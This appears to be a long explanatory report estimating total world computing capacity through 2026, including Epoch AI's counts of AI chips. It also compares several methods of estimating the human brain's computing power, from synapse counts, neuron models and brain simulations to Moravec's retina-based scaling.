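AI Impacts judged that the true total was probably lower than its calculation suggested, by a factor of up to four, which would bring the bottom of the range down to 7.5×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. But Hilbert and López's total for 2007 was 2×10²⁰ instructions per second, which AI Impacts treated as 2×10²⁰ FLOP/s, and it doubted that the world's capacity had shrunk since then. It therefore settled on a range of 2×10²⁰ to 1.5×10²¹ FLOP/s. If each FLOP takes three instructions instead of one, the 2007 total is only 6.5×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and 7.5×10¹⁹ would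 have been possible.

The revised range implied that capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, far below the 61% and 86% of the previous two decades. Grace had no firm explanation for the slowdown.

### Graphics chips and TPUs in 2023

AI Impacts returned to the question in April 2023. Its *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023* (2023) estimates a total of 3.98×10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41×10²¹ to 7.77×10²¹. TPUs, or Tensor Processing Units, are Google's own AI chips.

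This estimate also uses spending and price, but with separate figures for each year. AI Impacts multiplied each year's spending on GPUs by the 32-bit FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, then by the share of those GPUs still working, and added up the results. Its main estimate assumes that GPUs last six years on average. The spending figures come from market research firms that don't publish their full methods, and the speeds are probably peak ratings.

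As a check, AI Impacts compared the total with the training of PaLM, a large Google language model, which took 2.56×10²⁴ FLOP over 64 days. That is 4.6×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 0.01% of the computing power of the world's GPUs and TPUs. This share seems plausible, but 0.1% or 0.001% would too, so the check can't rule out an error of a factor of ten.

TPUs contribute an estimated 2.9×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than 1% of the total. This estimate was probably too low. According to later data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Google received about 185,000 TPU v4 chips in just the six months to March 2023, with a combined peak of 5.1×10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

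The 2023 estimate is stronger evidence against Naik's range than the cost check is. If all the world's GPUs reached only 4×10²¹ FLOP/s in 2023, the world is unlikely to have had 10²² FLOP/s in 2014.

### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Since then, most of the growth has been in chips built for AI data centres. Their makers rarely publish the number they sell, so Epoch AI infers it from company accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this works for Nvidia, the largest seller:

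1. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware for data centres every quarter. From February to October 2025, this was $111 billion.
2. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about the mix.
3. It divides the revenue for each model by an average price, which it estimates from press reports and analysts.

Prices are one source of error, because large buyers get discounts and some chips come as part of a complete server. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. These errors of 8% and 15% are small for a world total.

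Evidence on the other makers is more mixed. For Google, Epoch AI uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and for Huawei it combines analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips.

The next step is to convert different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this as a chip's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The H100's peak rate is 1.979×10¹⁵ operations per second. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 B300 chips. A B300's 8-bit peak is about 2.5 times that of an H100, so they count as 1.37 million H100e.

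Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now use it widely. In 16-bit arithmetic, the total in operations per second would be about half as large, though the number of H100e would barely change. An H100's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic is only a thirtieth of its 8-bit peak. The B300 and Google's TPUs have little or no hardware for 64-bit arithmetic.

### From 15 million H100e to the end of 2026

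Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gives a total of more than 15 million H100e. The calculation is simple:

15×10⁶ × 1.979×10¹⁵ = 3.0×10²² operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic

The data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from May, puts sales through the end of December at about 20 million H100e, or 4.0×10²² operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also gives roughly 20 million, but counts physical chips. The two figures match because the many chips weaker than an H100 roughly offset the stronger ones.

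Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. The count also includes chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference while sales are growing so fast, because most of the capacity is less than two years old.

Growth has slowed since the first years of the AI boom. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). In its October update, Epoch AI estimated that growth was about sixfold in 2023 and has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months.

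The slower rate allows a projection for 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists sales in the last quarter of 2025 for five makers, which add up to 4.5 million H100e. Annual growth of 2.5-fold means that each quarter's sales are about 26% higher than the last:

| Quarter | Sold, million H100e | Sold to date, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 4.5 | 20 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.7 | 26 |
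| April–June 2026 | 7.1 | 33 |
| July–September 2026 | 9.0 | 42 |
| October–December 2026 | 11.3 | 53 |

Two findings on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page fit this projection. Google's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 22% of the projected sales, the same share as in late 2025. Total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million would grow to 52 million by the end of December.

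If installation takes three months, the chips running in December 2026 are those sold by the end of September. Together they equal about 42 million H100e, or 8.3×10²² operations per second.

### A rough total for 2026

Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming graphics cards, phones and ordinary PCs. A world total must include them all, and the numbers below are round assumptions about how many of each are in use and how fast the average one is.

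An iPhone 18 Pro can probably perform 7×10¹³ 8-bit operations per second, but most phones are older or cheaper, so the average used here is 10¹³. If one PC in six has a gaming card rated at 10¹⁴, those cards alone bring the average for all PCs to 1.7×10¹³. The table rounds this up to 2×10¹³ to include the rest. Consoles range from current models to ones more than ten years old.

| Group | Number in use | 8-bit peak of each | 8-bit total | 32-bit peak of each | 32-bit total |
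|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 1×10¹³ | 5.0×10²² | 5×10¹¹ | 2.5×10²¹ |
| PCs | 1.5 billion | 2×10¹³ | 3.0×10²² | 3×10¹² | 4.5×10²¹ |
| Game consoles | 250 million | 1×10¹³ | 2.5×10²¹ | 5×10¹² | 1.3×10²¹ |
| AI chips | 42 million H100e | 1.979×10¹⁵ | 8.3×10²² | 4×10¹³ | 1.7×10²¹ |
| Total | | | 1.7×10²³ | | 1.0×10²² |

The 32-bit figure for AI chips covers only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 has a 32-bit peak of 6.7×10¹³ FLOP/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reach about 8×10¹³, but each counts as 2.5 H100e, so they provide only about 3×10¹³ per H100e. The table uses a figure between 3×10¹³ and 6.7×10¹³ per H100e.

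Which type of device has the most computing capacity depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, AI chips have half of the world's capacity, followed by phones with 30%. In 32-bit arithmetic, PCs lead with 45%, and AI chips have 17%. On an axis with 1 cm for each factor of ten, the 8-bit total is at 23.2 cm and the 32-bit total is at 22.0 cm.

The figures for phones, PCs and consoles could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so AI chips could have anywhere from 25% to 75% of the 8-bit total. The table also omits the main processors in servers and the chips in cars, televisions and other appliances, though these would probably add less than the uncertainty in the figure for phones.

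The 32-bit total agrees reasonably well with AI Impacts' estimate of 4×10²¹ FLOP/s for early 2023, since it would mean growth of about 2.5 times in less than four years. It is also close to an estimate based on a reader's comment on AI Impacts' older page. The reader assumed 4 billion personal devices in 2021 at 3 trillion FLOP/s each, which gives 1.2×10²² FLOP/s. The reader arrived at 1.2×10¹⁹ instead, having written 3 trillion as 3×10⁹.

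These totals also help with Grace's puzzle about the slowdown. The 32-bit total has grown by about 30% a year from 6.5×10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 2007. That is far below the earlier rates, so the slowdown seems real for 32-bit arithmetic, unless the 2007 figure was much too high. The 8-bit total has grown by about 51% a year from the same starting point. Much of the progress since 2007 has come from chips that do more operations by using shorter numbers.

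### Capacity in use

Most phones and PCs are nearly idle for most of the day, while AI chips are too expensive to leave idle. If all the phones, PCs and consoles in the table run at 1% of capacity, the top of Kurzweil's range for home computers, they perform about 8×10²⁰ operations per second in total.

AI chips don't reach their peak either. Large training runs commonly achieve around a third of the rated speed, and generating text for users often achieves less because memory limits it. Some of the work uses 16-bit arithmetic, which has half the peak rate of 8-bit. If AI chips average 20% of their 8-bit peak, they perform 1.7×10²² operations per second, about 20 times as many as all the consumer devices.

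AI chips therefore have about half of the installed 8-bit capacity but do about 95% of the computing. This result doesn't depend much on the exact share of peak capacity that each group uses. Even if AI chips ran at 5% of their peak, they would do five times as much computing as consumer devices running at 1%.

Only part of this work is for the best-known AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five largest developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had access to about 6 million H100e in December 2025, less than 40% of the 16 million then running. Other chips serve cloud customers or run the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media.

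Operations per second also understate the improvement in AI hardware. Epoch AI has a separate index of how well chips run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity on that measure grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations.

### DeLong's guess

In May 2026, the economist Brad DeLong guessed in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that the whole world had a computing capacity of 10²² 8-bit operations per second. He rated his Mac Studio desktop computer at 10¹⁴, a hundred-millionth of that total.

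This estimate is too low. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were probably running by the time he wrote, and they alone had four times the computing power he estimated for the whole world. His figure is also only about 10¹² operations per second for each person on Earth, far less than a recent phone can do.

DeLong guessed that between 4×10²⁰ and 5×10²⁰ of the total was in heavy use, mostly in data centres. The higher figure equals about 250,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Memphis data centres alone had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, more than twice as many, according to Epoch AI. A likely cause of the discrepancy is that DeLong mixed precisions. He cites a 2023 count of 25 to 30 exaFLOP/s for public clouds and supercomputers, which is in 64-bit arithmetic, but his own total is in 8-bit operations.

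He was right about idle time, though. He thought the heavily used machines did about 80% of the world's computing, while most other devices sat unused in pockets and on desks. He also thought these personal devices had most of the world's capacity, which is true in 32-bit arithmetic but doubtful in 8-bit.

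## The human brain, counted from neurons and synapses

The usual way to compare a brain's computing power with a computer's is to count the signals passing between the brain's cells and estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to model each one, since a brain has no clock speed or specification sheet.

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to its many ends. Each end almost touches another neuron at a junction called a synapse. The spike can release chemicals there that raise or lower the second neuron's voltage. The usual size of this effect is called the synapse's weight, and it changes as the brain learns.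 Most estimates count spikes through synapses, where each spike arriving at each synapse counts as one.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), makes the estimate in three steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
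2. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so there are 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.
3. Modelling each of these events takes 1 to 100 FLOP, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

At 1 cm per factor of ten, the result ranges from 13 to 17 cm. Of those 4 cm, 1 cm comes from the range of estimates for the number of synapses, 1 cm from the range for the firing rate, and 2 cm from the range for the FLOP per event.

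The number of neurons is the most certain of these inputs. In a 2009 study, Azevedo and colleagues counted an average of 86 billion in adult male brains, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is also uncertain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but most recordings from living animals show average rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These averages may be too high, because recording methods tend to pick out active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

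Carlsmith gives most weight to evidence from energy use. Every spike uses energy, and a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie found that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When Lennie chose every assumption to keep the energy per spike low, the estimate rose to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

Many earlier estimates assumed much higher rates. The table compares Carlsmith's inputs with those of the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil.

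| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second at each | Counted for each spike | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 operation | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 bit, with 64 bits to a FLOP | 1.6×10¹² |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 bits, each counted as an operation | 2.5×10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 calculation | 2×10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

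At one spike per second, Bostrom's result would fall to 2.5×10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's to 10¹⁴. All five estimates use the same method, so their rough agreement is not evidence that the method is right.

The least certain input is the number of FLOP per event. The low figure of 1 assumes that a spike simply adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition. The high figure starts from a 2010 estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith used his judgement to raise this to 100, leaving room for anything he had missed.

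These FLOP can be low-precision. Published estimates of the information stored in a synapse's weight run from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. His range should therefore be compared with computers' low-precision ratings. Summit's peak is twice the top of the range in 64-bit arithmetic and 33 times the top at low precision. The iPhone 18 Pro's Neural Engine, at about 7×10¹³ operations per second, is above the bottom of the range.

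### The cost of working out when neurons fire

A model also has to work out when each neuron fires, which can take roughly as much computation as modeling the synapses. There are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but Carlsmith counts FLOP for a synapse only when a spike arrives, while many models recalculate every neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more.

The amount of computation needed depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest model in the table below is the ReLU, a function common in AI systems. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The Izhikevich model uses two equations to imitate the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, calculates how electrically charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane.

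| Model of each neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3×10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2×10¹⁷ |
| Deep network imitating a cortical neuron | 2×10⁷ | 1 ms | 2×10²¹ |

The first three are close to or within the range for synapses, so including them would not change the estimate much. Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron is probably more than the brain's tasks require. The deep network would raise the total by at least four orders of magnitude.

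### Dendrites

The three models that need less computing power represent a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can strengthen or weaken each other before they reach the cell body. Dendrites also produce their own spikes, and one study of living animals found 5 to 10 times as many there as in the cell body.

Modeling dendrites separately might add little computation, as Carlsmith illustrates with an example suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions plus about 10 FLOP for the function that determines its output, or 1,010 FLOP in all. Suppose instead that ten dendrites each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function, and the cell body combines the ten results. The total is then 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Even if every input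 had its own function, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

This argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step, but Carlsmith's main estimate counts only spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second gets one spike per millisecond on average, which takes as little as 1 FLOP to process. Recalculating 100 dendrite functions every millisecond would take at least 100 FLOP, so dendrites could raise the low estimate a hundredfold or more. They might not if the model can recalculate only when new input arrives, or if it needs only a few functions per neuron, as several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected.

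### Modelling one neuron with a deep network

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They used a detailed computer model of a neuron from layer 5 of the cortex rather than a living cell. They fed random spikes to the model's synapses and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond.

A network with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. It predicted the spikes accurately and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage. Carlsmith calculated the cost of running it:

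1. At each millisecond, the first layer combines 35 values from each of 1,278 inputs in each of its 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions.
2. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of each.
3. The total is about 9 million of each per millisecond, or roughly 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron.

For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2×10²¹ FLOP/s. Skipping inputs that carry no spike would remove nearly all the computation in the first layer, but the other six layers would still require about 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s.

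Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are found at synapses and whose response depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed the receptors' effect from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calls the result "suggestive of possible lurking complexity" but not strong evidence by itself. The researchers expected that a smaller network might work, so the size of theirs is only an upper limit on the size needed. They also demanded very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, and the brain's tasks may not require that precision. The difficulty of predicting a system is also a poor measure of what it can compute, since a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it.

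An older study shows how much the required precision matters. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues used a small two-layer network to imitate a different detailed neuron model. The network explained 94% of the variation in how often the model neuron fired, which is a less precise target than its voltage at each millisecond. Neuroscientists still disagree about when exact spike timing matters and when the average rate is enough. Carlsmith guesses that the rate is enough in many cases, but not all.

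As a direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

### Other reasons for a higher figure

Using finer time steps could add more to the estimate of computing power than including any of the brain's other processes. If a model had to update all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second.

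Learning may take little computation by comparison. Sarpeshkar's estimate of 6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which includes learning, assumes 2.4×10¹⁴ synapses and 5 spikes per second. That gives 50 FLOP for each spike through a synapse. Computing the synapse's changing response takes 40 of these, leaving about 10 for learning and everything else. He meant his estimate as a lower bound, though, and learning would take far more computation if synapses had to be recalculated between spikes.

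Glia are non-neuronal brain cells. They were long thought to do only maintenance, but they may also help process information. The brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, far fewer than its synapses. If a model used 1,000 FLOP for each cell ten times a second, it would need another 8.5×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect many cells at once. Carlsmith finds it plausible that such processes matter to the brain's work but add little to the total, because modeling them would take far fewer FLOP than modeling the signals at synapses.

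### Reasons for a lower figure

All of these estimates assume that a computer would copy the brain's method. A better algorithm might need far fewer operations. Locusts, for example, have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could do that arithmetic directly, without simulating the cell.

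The brain may also use more parts than a computer would need. If a thousand neurons carry much the same signal so that random errors average out, one number could replace all of them. In simulations of a small circuit from the crab's stomach, very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced nearly the same rhythm, so a model would not have to reproduce each value precisely.

Calculating less often would also save work. Christiano suggested that a model could collect a neuron's inputs over many time steps and then work out all the resulting spikes together.

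Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that the way he found them may have favoured people who expected low requirements.

### Levels of brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set themselves a harder goal than Carlsmith's. They wanted to know what it would take to copy a particular brain in software so faithfully that the copy behaved like the original. They defined eleven levels of detail and estimated the cost of eight:

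| Level | What the model tracks | Items × FLOP × steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ × 1 × 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ | 10¹⁸ (should be 10¹⁹) |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules in each section | 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
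| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ × 10³ × 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ × 10³ × 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

The published figure for level 4 is a tenth of what its inputs imply, as Carlsmith also noticed. Sandberg and Bostrom did not estimate the processing needs of levels 1 and 2, which describe whole brain regions, or level 11, which describes quantum effects.

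The estimates span 28 orders of magnitude, compared with four for Carlsmith's range. Each successive level has more items to track, shorter time steps or both. Between levels 9 and 10, the number of items grows by four orders of magnitude and the number of steps per second by nine.

Two models of the same synapses can give very different totals, depending on how often they update each synapse. Level 4 updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, for a total of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If each synapse needed 10 FLOP only when a spike arrived, at one spike per second, the total would be 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

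A model at a given level of detail can leave out smaller-scale events if they affect larger ones only through a few quantities that the model can track. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. For example, a computer's logic can be copied without simulating the currents in its circuits, but no such shortcut works for turbulent fluids. Nobody has shown that the brain has scale separation, or at what level it would occur.

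At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants in an informal poll favoured levels 4 to 6, which require 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s using the corrected figure for level 4. All the world's computers in 2026 have a combined peak of roughly 10²² FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. By this measure, they could run one brain at level 5, but level 6 would need a thousand times as much computing power.

### The largest simulations of 2025 and 2026

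Recent simulations have reached the number of neurons in a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. A 2024 simulation on 14,012 GPUs had as many neurons but about half as many synapses.

Other groups have modelled fewer neurons. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that the model divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and calculates the voltage in each.

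Markus Diesmann's team at Germany's Jülich research centre showed that a spiking network could be scaled up to the size of the human cerebral cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes the team's plan for a full simulation, which would combine existing models of smaller brain regions.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | Computing time per second of brain activity |
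|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2010s | 1.86×10⁹ | 1.1×10¹³ | Single point | 2,482 s |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9×10⁶ | 2.6×10¹⁰ | Many compartments | About 32 s |
| LineShine, 2026 | 8.6×10¹⁰ | 1.0×10¹⁴ | Single point | Not stated |
| JUPITER, planned | 2×10¹⁰ | 1.0×10¹⁴ | Spiking | Not yet known |

The speed on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor, comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the speed on Fugaku comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

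The Fugaku run provides a rough check on how much computation detailed neuron models need. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31×10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If that speed and the 32 seconds describe the same run, simulating one second of brain activity took 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP, or 2.6×10¹⁰ per neuron. This is close to the 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s of the deep network that imitated a single neuron. For 86 billion neurons, the total would be 2.2×10²¹ FLOP/s, about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5, which describes the same kind of model. Human neurons may take more computation to simulate than mouse neurons, which would narrow the gap.

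The LineShine run is harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity its roughly 49 minutes of computing covered. The program averaged 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range, but running in real time could require a different speed. If each second of brain activity took 100 seconds to compute, running in real time would require 100 times that speed, or 2.4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

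The run shows that simulations of this type are limited more by moving data than by arithmetic. It used only 1.1% of the nodes' peak speed for 64-bit arithmetic. Its speed was close to LineShine's score on HPCG, a benchmark that also depends mostly on moving data. Delivering a spike takes little calculation, but the computer has to find the affected synapses, which are scattered through its memory.

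Neither simulation shows that its level of detail is enough to perform the brain's tasks. CerebroSim's synapses never change, so it cannot learn, and their weights are random numbers from a normal distribution. The program can save memory by regenerating the synapses when needed, which would be impossible if they stored anything the brain had learned. The Fugaku model reproduces a brain at rest. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its developers, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

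Simulating a brain takes more than computing power, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them all would take 6×10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as a games console can provide. Yet as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations.

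## The human brain, estimated from function, energy and communication

Counting spikes through synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending partly on how many FLOP each spike needs. Other methods don't require that number. One starts with the computing power a computer needs for a task that part of the brain can also do, and scales it up to the whole brain. Another estimates the most computation the brain could do on 20 watts, and a third compares how fast brains and computers move information.

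### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus used to rate early machines, worked on robots that could see. In the early 1970s he compared the brain's switching with that of computer circuits and estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹² operations per second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the mid-1980s he made a new estimate based on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

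The retina's output comes from about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each signals differences in light, across space or over time, in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs detect edges and motion in much the same way, so their cost gives a conversion rate. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, works it out:

1. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
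2. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. The whole brain therefore needs 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

At three instructions per FLOP, that is about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s.

Moravec had first scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He switched to volume in the 1990s because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Even the ratio of sizes is uncertain. In a later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, he put the retina at 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy. Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure for the retina is 0.4 grams, which makes it less than 4,000 times as heavy. Carlsmith compares several ways of scaling:

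| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or mass | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² |

Anders Sandberg objected to using volume, because the two tissues have different structures, and preferred neurons.

The starting figure of 1,000 MIPS may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. But Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed for robot vision to be accurate.

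Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was thinking of efficient programs that would do the job of a group of a thousand neurons without simulating the individual neurons.

### The chart of MIPS against megabytes

The chart in Moravec (1998), *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, plots processing speed in MIPS against memory in megabytes, both on logarithmic axes. Moravec placed each animal or machine at the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. On this scale an insect has about 1 MIPS. A human has 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes, which allows one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses.

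A computer needs far more power to mimic a brain than to match a person at arithmetic. Moravec rated people at less than a millionth of a MIPS for general calculation, which fits Nordhaus's clerk, who does 0.14 additions per second. The rating for mimicking the brain is more than 14 orders of magnitude higher. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is similarly rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

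Moravec used chess to check his estimate. He rated Deep Blue's computing power for chess at about a thirtieth of his figure for a human brain, so its match with Kasparov is consistent with the estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found this plausible but had no separate evidence for the fraction. Better software has also reduced the search speed needed to beat a champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

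He also pointed out that computers had long had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, the same ratio as between his figures for the brain's memory and speed. A computer with that ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory. The match is weak evidence for the brain's speed, because the pattern did not last. Summit, for example, had about 2.8 petabytes of memory and could have run through it in a seventieth of a second at its 64-bit peak.

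### Deep-network models of the retina

More recent models are designed to predict exactly when ganglion cells fire. In 2017, Eleanor Batty and colleagues trained a small neural network on recordings from primate retinas, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a network on recordings from salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells themselves.

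Both networks need far more computation than Moravec allowed:

| Model | Per ganglion cell, per second | Whole retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10³ instructions | 10⁹ | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | 10⁷ FLOP | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Batty and colleagues | 10⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

Carlsmith treats the higher figures as only weak evidence, partly because the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. The 2019 network takes about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s whether it models ten cells or 2,500, since nearly all the computation is in layers that the cells share. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, but a typical experiment covers 5 to 15. Assuming ten would make the figure for the whole retina 200 times as high.

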